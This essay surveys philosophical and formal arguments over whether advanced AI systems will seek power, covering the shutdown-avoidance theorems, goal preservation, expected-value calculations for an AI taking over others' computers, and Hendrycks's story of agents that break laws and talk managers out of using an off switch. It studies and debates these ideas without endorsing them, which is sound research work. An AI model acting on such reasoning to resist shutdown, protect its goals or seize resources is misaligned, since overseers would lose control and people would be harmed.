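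This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little. Suppose that energy from a valley would let the agent gain 10 units elsewhere, and that it could lose at most 3 units from any change to the valley. Every optimal plan then includes taking the energy. Whether a penalty would protect the person in Russell's coffee problem depended on the same comparison. The model also allows for trade, but a sufficiently powerful agent would trade with the people in a region only if it gained more by trading than by taking what they had.

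Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip one. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it will burn all the bits in that region or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it will set bits to 1 and burn others, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, it does not preserve the region's original arrangement, even if someone living there wanted to keep it.

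The agent in this model knows everything relevant and finds the best plan. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's destruction only crudely, for example by saying that its actions stop having any effect. The theorems are mathematically easy, as they acknowledge, because if taking something has no drawback and helps with what an agent wants, the best plan will include taking it. The theorems don't establish how often real resources have so little drawback.

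### Power without rewards

Tarsney objects that such theorems assume too much about an agent's goals and surroundings to support a claim about a wide range of both. Turner and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which some branches represent the agent's choices, others represent chance events, and each path leads to a final outcome. A complete plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent has more power at points in the tree from which it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. The agent gives each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility.

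Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random to represent ignorance about what it wants. The draw can take any form as long as it does not favour any outcome over another, does not rule out any range of utilities, and almost never leaves the agent indifferent between all outcomes. If two choices are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

Tarsney then considers an agent choosing between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Whether power is convergent depends on the definition of a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney considers several.

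On the simplest definition, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if the agent could bring about all the same lotteries from it and at least one more. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, meaning that an agent with randomly drawn utilities is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. As in Carlsmith's comparison of smaller and larger sets of options, the agent can't do worse with more to choose from. For some utilities, an additional lottery is better than all the others, and this stays true if those utilities change slightly. There is therefore some chance of drawing utilities that make the more powerful position strictly better. In all other cases the two positions are equally good and the agent picks at random.

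Interiority, a more demanding condition, requires every lottery available in the weaker position to lie strictly inside the range available in the stronger one, so that the agent could adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might give an agent this kind of power if they made it more effective at whatever it tried to do. Power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it will choose the stronger position, because there it can improve on its favourite lottery from the weaker position by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

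The agent will even take a risky path to the stronger position over a safe path to the weaker one, as long as the chance of disaster is small enough. How small the chance must be depends on the agent's utilities.

Both definitions lend some support to items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever happens without it. If it could have brought about the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power by inclusion. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then neither definition applies. For example, someone who buys a house can live in it but can no longer spend the money on a boat.

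Permuted inclusion covers more choices by ignoring which outcomes the agent can bring about. One position gives at least as much power as another if we can relabel outcomes so that its lotteries include all of the other's. Power in this sense is weakly convergent. Since the random draw doesn't favour any outcome, relabelling doesn't change how likely the agent is to prefer a set of lotteries, and adding lotteries can't make the set worse.

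But power in this sense isn't strictly convergent, because the additional options may only help agents that would have chosen that position anyway. Suppose going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is the same lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent will still go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first. These two preferences are equally likely. Tarsney restores strict convergence with a fourth definition, which still allows outcomes to be swapped but requires the weaker position's lotteries to lie strictly inside the stronger one's range.

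### Why power can't rank every choice

Each of these definitions leaves many pairs of positions unranked. A score for how much power any position gives would be more useful, because we could use it to predict which position an agent was more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no such score can work for every random draw the conditions allow.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position B, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a probability of 3/12 and each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

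An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the tenth a utility of 0. It prefers position A, where it rules out the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1, to position B, where it gets 11/12. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It gets 1/9 in A and 3/12 in B, so it prefers B. One random draw could make nearly all agents easy to please, and another could make nearly all of them hard to please, so any score that ranks one position above the other would be wrong for one of the draws.

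To predict the choice, we would need to know something about what agents want, such as whether they mostly want to avoid a few very bad outcomes or reach a few very good ones. Levinstein and Rushing made a similar point with examples such as money and the presidency. Tarsney's proof goes further because it applies to any definition of power that doesn't depend on how agents get their goals.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be nearly as good. Most agents would therefore be tempted by such power unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it.

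If AI agents instead live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power and seeking it carries great risks, the thesis may not help much in predicting what they will do. Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion by comparing what an agent could gain with what it would have to risk. Tarsney adds that we may not need precise odds to decide whether to worry, since even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be reason enough.

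These results also don't show that a powerful agent would take power away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any of the others suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that wants power would also have reason to disempower others.

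### From ideal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems don't find optimal policies, but the counting argument doesn't require them to. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that it is enough for a decision procedure to be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

In the Pac-Man example, the game can end in three ways: Pac-Man dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so each assignment that favours death can be paired with two of its own that favour survival. More generally, if each setting that leads to one kind of outcome can be paired with *n* settings of its own that lead to another kind, at least *n* times as many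 settings lead to the second kind.

The theorem covers a very wide range of procedures, including one that picks an ending at random. That procedure survives two times out of three without any goal, so a "tendency" in this sense needn't involve wanting to survive. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always picks the ghost, because no setting could redirect it.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, couldn't get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explored much better, so changing its rewards could direct it to many different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable systems will be retargetable towards outcomes that require power in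 the real world. Their speculation depends on the assumption that training a system with different rewards gives it different goals, which they suggest but don't prove.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers what a system might learn from a particular training process. Several goals can fit the same training equally well. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

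Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent that enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can keep returning to any of *n* states. They prove that at least *n* / (*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training would lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least nine in ten when there are nine such states. The proof takes a goal that favours shutdown and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the *n* states. Before the swap, the agent could collect the shutdown reward only once. Now it can collect that reward repeatedly by carrying on, so it prefers to carry on. The swap doesn't change how the agent should have behaved in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well.

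The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and be equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. It must be patient and have a finite number of states and actions. Rewards can't be negative, because an agent that expected only negative rewards from continuing might prefer to shut down. The agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training, and it must never have been shut down during training. That last condition rules out the obvious precaution of training the agent to accept being shut down. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge most of these simplifications and hope that others will relax them.

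Turner now regards the earlier work on optimal policies as a mistake. On the website TurnTrout, Turner calls the approach "misleading as an alignment frame" and thinks the 2022 theorem is more likely to apply to realistic agents. Another researcher had argued years earlier that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, require infinite computing power, and be more like a cheat sheet than a skill. For example, natural selection favoured reproduction in humans, but the best possible brain for reproducing would probably contain vast knowledge from birth, and thinking about that brain wouldn't help predict what people do.

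Turner first replied that a simplified model was a reasonable place to start, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the criticism had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems show something interesting about planners, if the numbers attached to states represent what the planner itself wants, in terms of its own picture of the world. Those numbers needn't match the rewards its developers used, because rewards change a system during training but don't guarantee that it will end up seeking them.

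On this reading, the relabellings are different goals that a system might have, and a prediction about real systems depends on which of those goals training tends to produce. Turner's critic suspected that the goals produced by training would differ greatly from a random selection of reward functions. For instance, neural networks might learn rules about how to behave much more easily than they learn to plan. A system like that could earn high rewards in training without having a reason to seek power.

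## The case that usefulness does not make power-seeking likely

Most people who doubt that AI systems will seek power accept that power would be useful to them, but doubt that its usefulness is much evidence of what a system will do. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom writes that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it and would probably fail.

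### Three claims about power

Thorstad separates three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest, which a forecast of catastrophe requires, is that many agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

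The two weaker claims are plainly true of Thorstad when it comes to money, since he has many uses for it and very much hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, because although he might sometimes bend his scruples, he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. Even fewer people try to gain permanent control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

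Each claim needs its own argument because each depends on different things. Whether money is useful depends on a goal and the circumstances. Whether someone pursues it also depends on their other goals, since they must choose between them, and how far they will go depends on what they would have to give up. Showing that an AI system has a use for power therefore does not show whether it cares about anything that would hold it back.

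Carlsmith answered that power is hard for people to get but might be easy for an advanced AI system to get. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the downsides will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to make such assumptions. The objection is only partly right. Skill reduces the time a plan takes and the chance that it fails, whatever the agent wants, but it doesn't determine how much the agent minds harming people to get its way.

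### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs by Turner and colleagues, but he denies that they support the strongest claim. One of his objections, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad thinks avoiding shutdown matters mainly later in the argument, to explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, and doesn't show that any system would try.

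Power in the theorems' sense is also compatible with harmless goals. An agent that wants to save the whales, benefit humanity or drink green tea has reason to put itself in a good position to do so. Keeping options open does not clearly require getting rid of people, either. Gallow points out that an agent might face fewer choices in a world without people, since other agents tend to force decisions on it.

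This objection succeeds against the conjecture about resources, but it understates the importance of the result about shutdown. The theorems cover most reward functions, including those unrelated to ruling anybody. If ordinary goals gave real systems a reason to resist shutdown, people would lose an important kind of control over them, even if no system sought further power.

Thorstad calls another objection *motivational inertness*. The theorems count the ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes, but an agent acts on the values it has. Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady at a crossing, and he gives helping her across a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. If we swap the two values, he robs her, so half of the possible assignments lead him to commit a crime. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the assignments do, because helping her gets the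 highest value in only a quarter of them. With 99 crimes to choose from, the share is 99%. But Thorstad's actual values still rank helping her highest, so adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more dangerous to her.

The count would matter if he could easily have ended up with any of those other values. He thinks he couldn't, given how people acquire values, and that the same may be true of AI systems able to learn values from reasonably well-chosen training. A defender can reply that the reassignments represent our ignorance of what a system wants. That is a fair use of them, but then anything we learn about the system's training should change the count. Krakovna and Kramar took a step in this direction by considering only goals that fit a system's training, though they assumed all such goals were equally likely.

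In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices people will make, not what would happen if they used no judgement. He also thinks that many arguments treat AI systems as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because a system could understand the reasons and be unmoved by them, as a con artist is. Thorstad accepts that someone might argue for this, but says that so far people have mostly assumed it.

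### Dreamland

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the threat may be easy to fix. He imagines giving an agent access to Dreamland, a network of states that it can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other in one step, and it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep.

The patient agent described earlier had to choose between a shutdown state and a hub leading to nine permanent end states. With rewards drawn at random, it preferred shutdown in one draw out of ten. If we replace the shutdown state with a Dreamland of 99 states, and let the agent stay in whichever one it likes, there are 108 states where it could spend the rest of time. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent enters Dreamland in 99 draws out of 108, or about 92% of the time. People are just as safe from an agent in Dreamland as from one that is switched off, so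 the change makes the agent much more likely to choose the safe option.

Anyone who relies on counting states can either accept this result or reject it. If they accept it, developers could make most agents harmless by building them a big enough Dreamland. If they reject it, they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about the same. If all 99 states have the same reward, they count as one, and the agent enters Dreamland on one draw out of ten, as before. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response. But anyone who gives it concedes that the number of states doesn't determine what an agent will do, and the prediction about shutdown came from counting states.

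A defender could respond by counting only outcomes that differ in ways an agent is likely to care about. Shutdown and Dreamland would each count as roughly one such outcome, while the world outside would contain many. This restores the original prediction, but the defender must now say which differences an AI system will care about, and that can't be derived from a theorem about relabelling states.

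It would be simpler to look at the goals people actually give to machines. Russell's coffee robot gets no reward for counting sheep, so it has no reason to enter Dreamland, however large Dreamland is. This is a good reason to doubt that Dreamland would work as a safety measure. But it depends on the robot's goals, and Thorstad thinks the argument should have started with those.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

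Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that we should treat them as drawn at random. He then asks which choices this makes more likely. He gives each complete way the world could turn out a number, its utility, for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. Before the draw, every world's utility has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. Each world's utility is also independent of the others. Once its desires are drawn, the agent maximises expected utility.

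When an agent with random utilities makes a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, Gallow finds that it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would make it vastly richer. This seems to conflict with Tarsney's proof that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position that gives it more power, but the two define outcomes differently. Tarsney compares positions from which an agent could bring about some of the same results. Gallow includes the agent's own choice in the outcome, so having coffee after seizing a bank is a different outcome from having coffee without seizing one, and the agent may value them very differently. For instance, an agent that loves calculating pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people into computers.

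When there are three or more options, random desires do make some choices likelier than others. Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that might lead to any of many worlds has an expected utility that averages many random numbers, so it usually comes out near the middle. An action that leads to one world for certain gets a single random number, which is more often very high or very low, and an option has to score high to beat all the others. If the numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an action *A* has standard deviation

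σ × √(Σ P(*w* | *A*)²),

where *w* ranges over the worlds the action might lead to. This equals σ when the result is certain and σ/2 when four worlds are equally likely.

The effect is small in the example Gallow gives. Among three actions that leave different amounts to chance, the agent has about a 38% probability of choosing the most predictable, 33% for the next and 29% for the least predictable. Without bias, each probability would be about 33%. He also proves that with *n* actions, no action's probability can fall below 1/2 to the power *n* − 1, which is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four.

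An agent whose preferences are drawn at random is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. It knows in advance what they are. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent has a nine in ten chance of waiting on the first day. This resembles what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards power or survival in any ordinary sense.

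He illustrates this with Russian roulette. At each stage an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most five rounds, it has six plans: take the safe option at one of the five stages, or play every round. Only one of these plans starts with the safe option. If the agent is equally likely to adopt any of them, it plays at least one round five times out of six, so the bias towards having more choices makes it more likely to risk its life.

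The plans that involve roulette also leave more to chance, so the bias towards predictable results counts against them. When a reader raised a case in which these two biases conflicted, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger. Anyone using such results to forecast an AI system's choices faces the same difficulty, because the options in most real choices differ in both respects.

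Gallow finds support for only one of the five goals on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires unchanged. He finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. The bias towards predictability may even make agents less likely to pursue some of these goals. An agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what the improved version will choose, and new technology often has unforeseen results. If the agent is new and disruptive, its survival might make the future less predictable than its destruction would.

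The biases Gallow does find make some actions more likely than others, but not likely overall. He observes that someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still unlikely to exterminate humanity. Gallow concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

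The doubtful part of this work is the random draw. People usually value similar outcomes similarly, but an agent in Gallow's model would do so only by coincidence. For example, a person who wants coffee generally doesn't care which lift it came up in. An AI system that cared only about whether the coffee arrived would be in the situation Tarsney's theorem describes, where extra money can help but never hurt.

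Gallow agrees that this is the place to object, but asks critics to say which probabilities they would use instead. The disagreement is then about what training makes real systems care about. If they care only about results, they will usually prefer more power. If they also care about how they get results, just as people who want money may still refuse to rob a bank, Gallow's even odds may be closer to correct. Strong enough scruples would make the odds of power-seeking much lower than even.

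### Whether agents will protect their goals

Gallow finds more support for goal preservation than for any other item on Bostrom's list, but other philosophers have challenged this item directly. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires taking suitable means to the goals one has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

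Suppose that Omohundro's robot plays chess all morning, then at noon switches its goal from winning at chess to winning at checkers. Before and after the switch, it does what its current goal requires. It will win no more games of chess, but it never neglects winning at chess while that is its goal.

One reader's reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, on the forum LessWrong, is that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values. Such a system maximises

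E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)],

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, and *V*₀ is how the system values states now, before any change. The robot would then decide about the switch at 11:59, while it still cared about chess. If it expected to win 40 games that afternoon by keeping its goal and none after changing it, it would keep its goal. The reader thinks that people are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem to be a bit like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't.

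Gallow shows how strong a reason an agent of this sort has to keep its desires. Suppose that it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing its desires now would make it certain to choose *a*. It could end up in three worlds: *a* with new desires, *a* with old desires, or *b* with old desires. Changing its desires gives it the first, and keeping them gives it whichever of the other two it currently prefers. If we draw the value of each world independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best in two draws out of three.

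In the remaining third, the agent most prefers the world in which its desires change, so it has good reason to change them. Gallow also describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button changes its desire back. If the agent refused to press the left button in order to protect its goal, it would never achieve that goal. If it does press the button, it can press it again on every other turn.

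The timing objection succeeds against the claim that any rational agent *must* protect its goals, but it is weaker against the prediction that planners usually will. People normally plan by comparing futures according to their present values, and a system that plans this way will usually try to keep those values. The objection still allows for a capable system that pursues whatever goal it has at the moment and lets people replace that goal. Such a system wouldn't be making a mistake, so its makers needn't expect greater intelligence to make it start protecting its goals.

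### How much power is worth seeking

Even an agent with a clear use for more power may want only a little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, because it may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. AI systems might likewise want power, but not enough to drive humanity extinct.

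Even a weak preference against taking power can outweigh its usefulness. Suppose an AI system values completing a task at 1 and has a 0.99 chance of succeeding. Taking over another company's computers could raise that chance to 0.999, adding 0.009 to its expected value. But the system also values people keeping what belongs to them, and it counts the takeover as a loss of 0.02. The takeover would therefore lower its expected value from 0.99 to 0.979, so it should leave the computers alone.

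If the system had started with a 0.5 chance of success, 0.979 would have been a large improvement, and the takeover would have been the right choice by the system's own goals. A system's scruples therefore protect people best when it can already do its job well, because a system with an extremely difficult task has much more to gain from the same takeover.

Some goals would reverse the decision even for a system that was already doing well. A system indifferent to people would not subtract the 0.02, so it would favor any improvement that carried no risk. But a takeover might fail, and since the system has only 0.009 to gain, the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.9% chance of ruining the task.

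An unbounded goal can greatly increase what a system stands to gain from power. Suppose the system wants as many paperclips as possible, and more resources would let it make a hundred times as many. Success is now worth 100 rather than 1, and only a drawback of nearly 99 would deter the system, so a small concern for people no longer makes any difference. Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for cases like this, in which a system cares about people but can gain so much of something else that the gain outweighs its concern for them.

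Long-term goals can have the same effect. If the task recurs every year and the computers last, the system gains 0.009 a year, and by the third year its total gain exceeds a one-time loss of 0.02. But this assumes that the system minds only the act of taking over. If it minds people being without their computers, it loses 0.02 every year, and the takeover is never worthwhile. Disempowering humanity would do lasting harm, so a system that cared about people for as long as it cared about its task would count that harm for just as long.

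The most dangerous goals are therefore long-term, unbounded and nearly indifferent to people. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often be slightly misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ a little from the ones we would like. A system might, for example, care slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But he asks why we should expect such a small error to grow into one that makes the loss of human control acceptable to the system.

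One answer is that training can teach a system the wrong goal, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. In a similar game, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that the range of such errors should narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. A language model, for example, could easily explain why hoarding keys was a mistake.

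Thorstad tested one of Russell's examples on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told the model to suppose that it was superintelligent and had only this aim, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, answering that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

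The refusal is good evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as Russell's imagined system does. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has asked it about ethics and breaking a rule would help. To refuse, the model only had to recognise a monstrous plan that someone else had described. A conversation also can't measure whether a system's concern for people is worth 0.02 to it or 0.002, which was the question in the arithmetic above.

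### Whether the thesis predicts anything

A more radical criticism is that instrumental convergence is too vague to be right or wrong. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on LessWrong in October 2026, Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have led to a meaningful prediction about the real world, and suspects that no definition can fix this. Even on the most favourable reading, Arepo thinks, it does much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should. Yet people worried about AI still rely heavily on it when they predict that AI systems will take over, and some used it to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Arepo, who doesn't claim to be an expert, would replace it with something better grounded in evidence.

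*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* identifies a more specific gap in Bostrom's argument. The argument assumes that resources or survival would promote an agent's goal, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, then whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. A robot is more likely to deliver coffee if it steals a van than if it stands still, but not more likely than if it walks to the café next door. The paper considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis.

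The article *Instrumental convergence* states the thesis more exactly, which partly answers the charge. An agent's instrumental strategy is whatever it does because it expects this to bring about its goal, and the thesis is that very different goals can lead to very similar strategies. Suppose we found a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could infer that somebody built it for a purpose, without knowing which one, because many purposes would make such cables useful and few natural processes would produce them. This is an ordinary inference from evidence and could be wrong.

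Someone who finds the cables infers a goal from a strategy, which is also easier than predicting that an AI system will seek power from the fact that it has a goal. Seeking power is one strategy among many, so that prediction requires knowing how often goals lead to it.

Calling the thesis incoherent is too strong, since Tarsney and Gallow both state versions exact enough to prove things about, and Gallow finds that several items on Bostrom's list fail his test. But Arepo has a point about how people use the thesis, because they can do so in a way that lets nothing a system does count against it. If the system grabs resources, they can say the thesis predicted it, and if it doesn't, they can say its goal was too short-term or the risks were too high.

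The remedy is to state the numbers beforehand. The system that could raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999 by taking over would gain 0.009, so it should refuse if the penalty for the takeover is 0.02 and accept if it is 0.002. Nobody can measure such values precisely in a real AI system, but researchers can vary how much a system stands to gain, how likely it is to get caught and how much harm it would do. A planner that seeks power as a means should seek it more as the gain rises and less as the risk rises. If a system takes resources just as often when they are useless to it, it is probably acting on a habit from training or has come to pursue them for their own sake.

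## Whether a drive for power needs natural selection

Many animals guard food or territory even when it does them no good, because natural selection has built the habit into them. An AI system with a habit like that would seek power without first working out that power was useful. Whether AI could acquire such a habit depends on what produces them.

Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that the drive for power comes from evolution. They describe intelligence as an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They think people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence was the key to social dominance and so to having offspring. Female Asian elephants, which are also intelligent, form close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the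 males, which compete for mates, frequently fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who expect AI to seek power confuse thinking with wanting. Jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. He argues that humans have goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because human reasoning evolved through competition, and that engineers designing a mind needn't include those goals. Pinker thinks a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, generous comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

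The elephants are good evidence that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate others, but not that it can lack a drive to survive. A female elephant that never fights for rank still looks for water and runs from danger. Selection has given every animal in these examples a drive to survive, but it has produced a drive to dominate only where dominating others led to more offspring. An AI system could therefore acquire a drive to survive without wanting to dominate others.

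As TurnTrout points out, the fact that evolution produces survival instincts also doesn't mean that nothing else can. Training might produce them, or a system might arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning, like Russell's coffee robot. Pinker himself defines intelligence as the ability to use novel means to reach a goal, and power is a means to many goals. Zador, LeCun and Pinker are probably right that a machine doesn't acquire an inborn wish to survive or dominate just by being clever, but that doesn't weaken the case that it might seek survival or power as a means to another goal.

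Pinker separately answers that case by arguing that a system brilliant enough to take over the world wouldn't make elementary blunders about what people had asked it to do. This argument has the same weakness as Thorstad's version.

The argument from evolution also holds only as long as machines don't evolve. Human Progress reports that Pinker accepts this and would no longer expect superintelligent systems to be harmless if people forced them to compete in an unsupervised tournament of variation and selection.

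### How selection works without foresight

Suppose that a large population of bacteria contains a few that swim away from a poison slightly sooner than the rest. They survive a little more often, so they leave 5% more copies per generation. If they start as one in a thousand, there are 999 others for each of them, and every generation multiplies their relative numbers by 1.05. They make up half the population after *t* generations, where

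1.05^*t* = 999, so *t* = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142.

After 71 generations, the early swimmers are still only about 3% of the population. They reach half after 142 generations, and after another 142 the late swimmers are down to one in a thousand. Bacteria that divide every half hour would get through the first 142 generations in three days, while people, at 25 years a generation, would need about 3,500 years.

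These bacteria don't predict anything or want to live. The poison kills more of those that leave late, so the survivors' descendants behave as though they valued their lives. They may also swim away from a harmless chemical that resembles the poison, because selection has preserved the response without the reason for it. Each such change is small, but thousands in succession can produce something as elaborate as an eye.

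Selection can only spread variants that already exist. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start. In the example above, starting from one in a million would double the wait to 283 generations. Lo and Zhao find that a population adapts faster if its members can learn and pass on what they learn, and faster still if they can also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. Software can do both, so evolution among AI systems needn't be as slow as it is among animals.

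The calculation also doesn't depend on what the variant does. If a breeder made 5% more copies of the most docile programs, docility would spread at the same rate. To predict what selection would do to AI, we have to know why some systems would be copied more than others.

### Hendrycks's case that selection already applies

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even life. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development will meet all three. Companies build many AI systems and adapt them to different jobs, later systems keep much of what worked in earlier ones, and some designs spread while others disappear.

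Hendrycks then argues that selfish systems will spread fastest, and illustrates this with a fictional story about competing companies. One company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus illegal ones, so it does better when breaking the law is advantageous, even if it rarely does so. Other companies copy the more successful designs. After months without a mistake, managers stop checking the agents' work and give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that convince people an off switch is a needless liability stay in use longer.

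In this story, nobody sets out to build a power-seeking machine, and a careful developer can't prevent the outcome alone, because careless developers' systems will outcompete those of careful developers. Animals may evolve to help their relatives, or others that return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would reliably protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are.

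Hendrycks's account combines selection with the reasoning that Omohundro described. Hendrycks expects many agents to preserve themselves because they can't achieve their goals otherwise. Selection then determines which of these agents become common. If an agent that talks its managers out of switching it off gets copied more often, its successors will inherit whatever made it do so, and after enough generations they might do it without reasoning that it serves their goals.

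How soon this could happen depends on how long a generation takes. Hendrycks imagines AI systems producing new versions of themselves so fast that millions of generations fit into a human lifetime. At one generation a minute, a variant with a 5% advantage would grow from one in a thousand to half the population in under two and a half hours. If each generation is instead a new model that a company releases every four months, the same change would take 47 years. The forecast of rapid change therefore depends on AI systems having already taken over much of the work of making AI systems.

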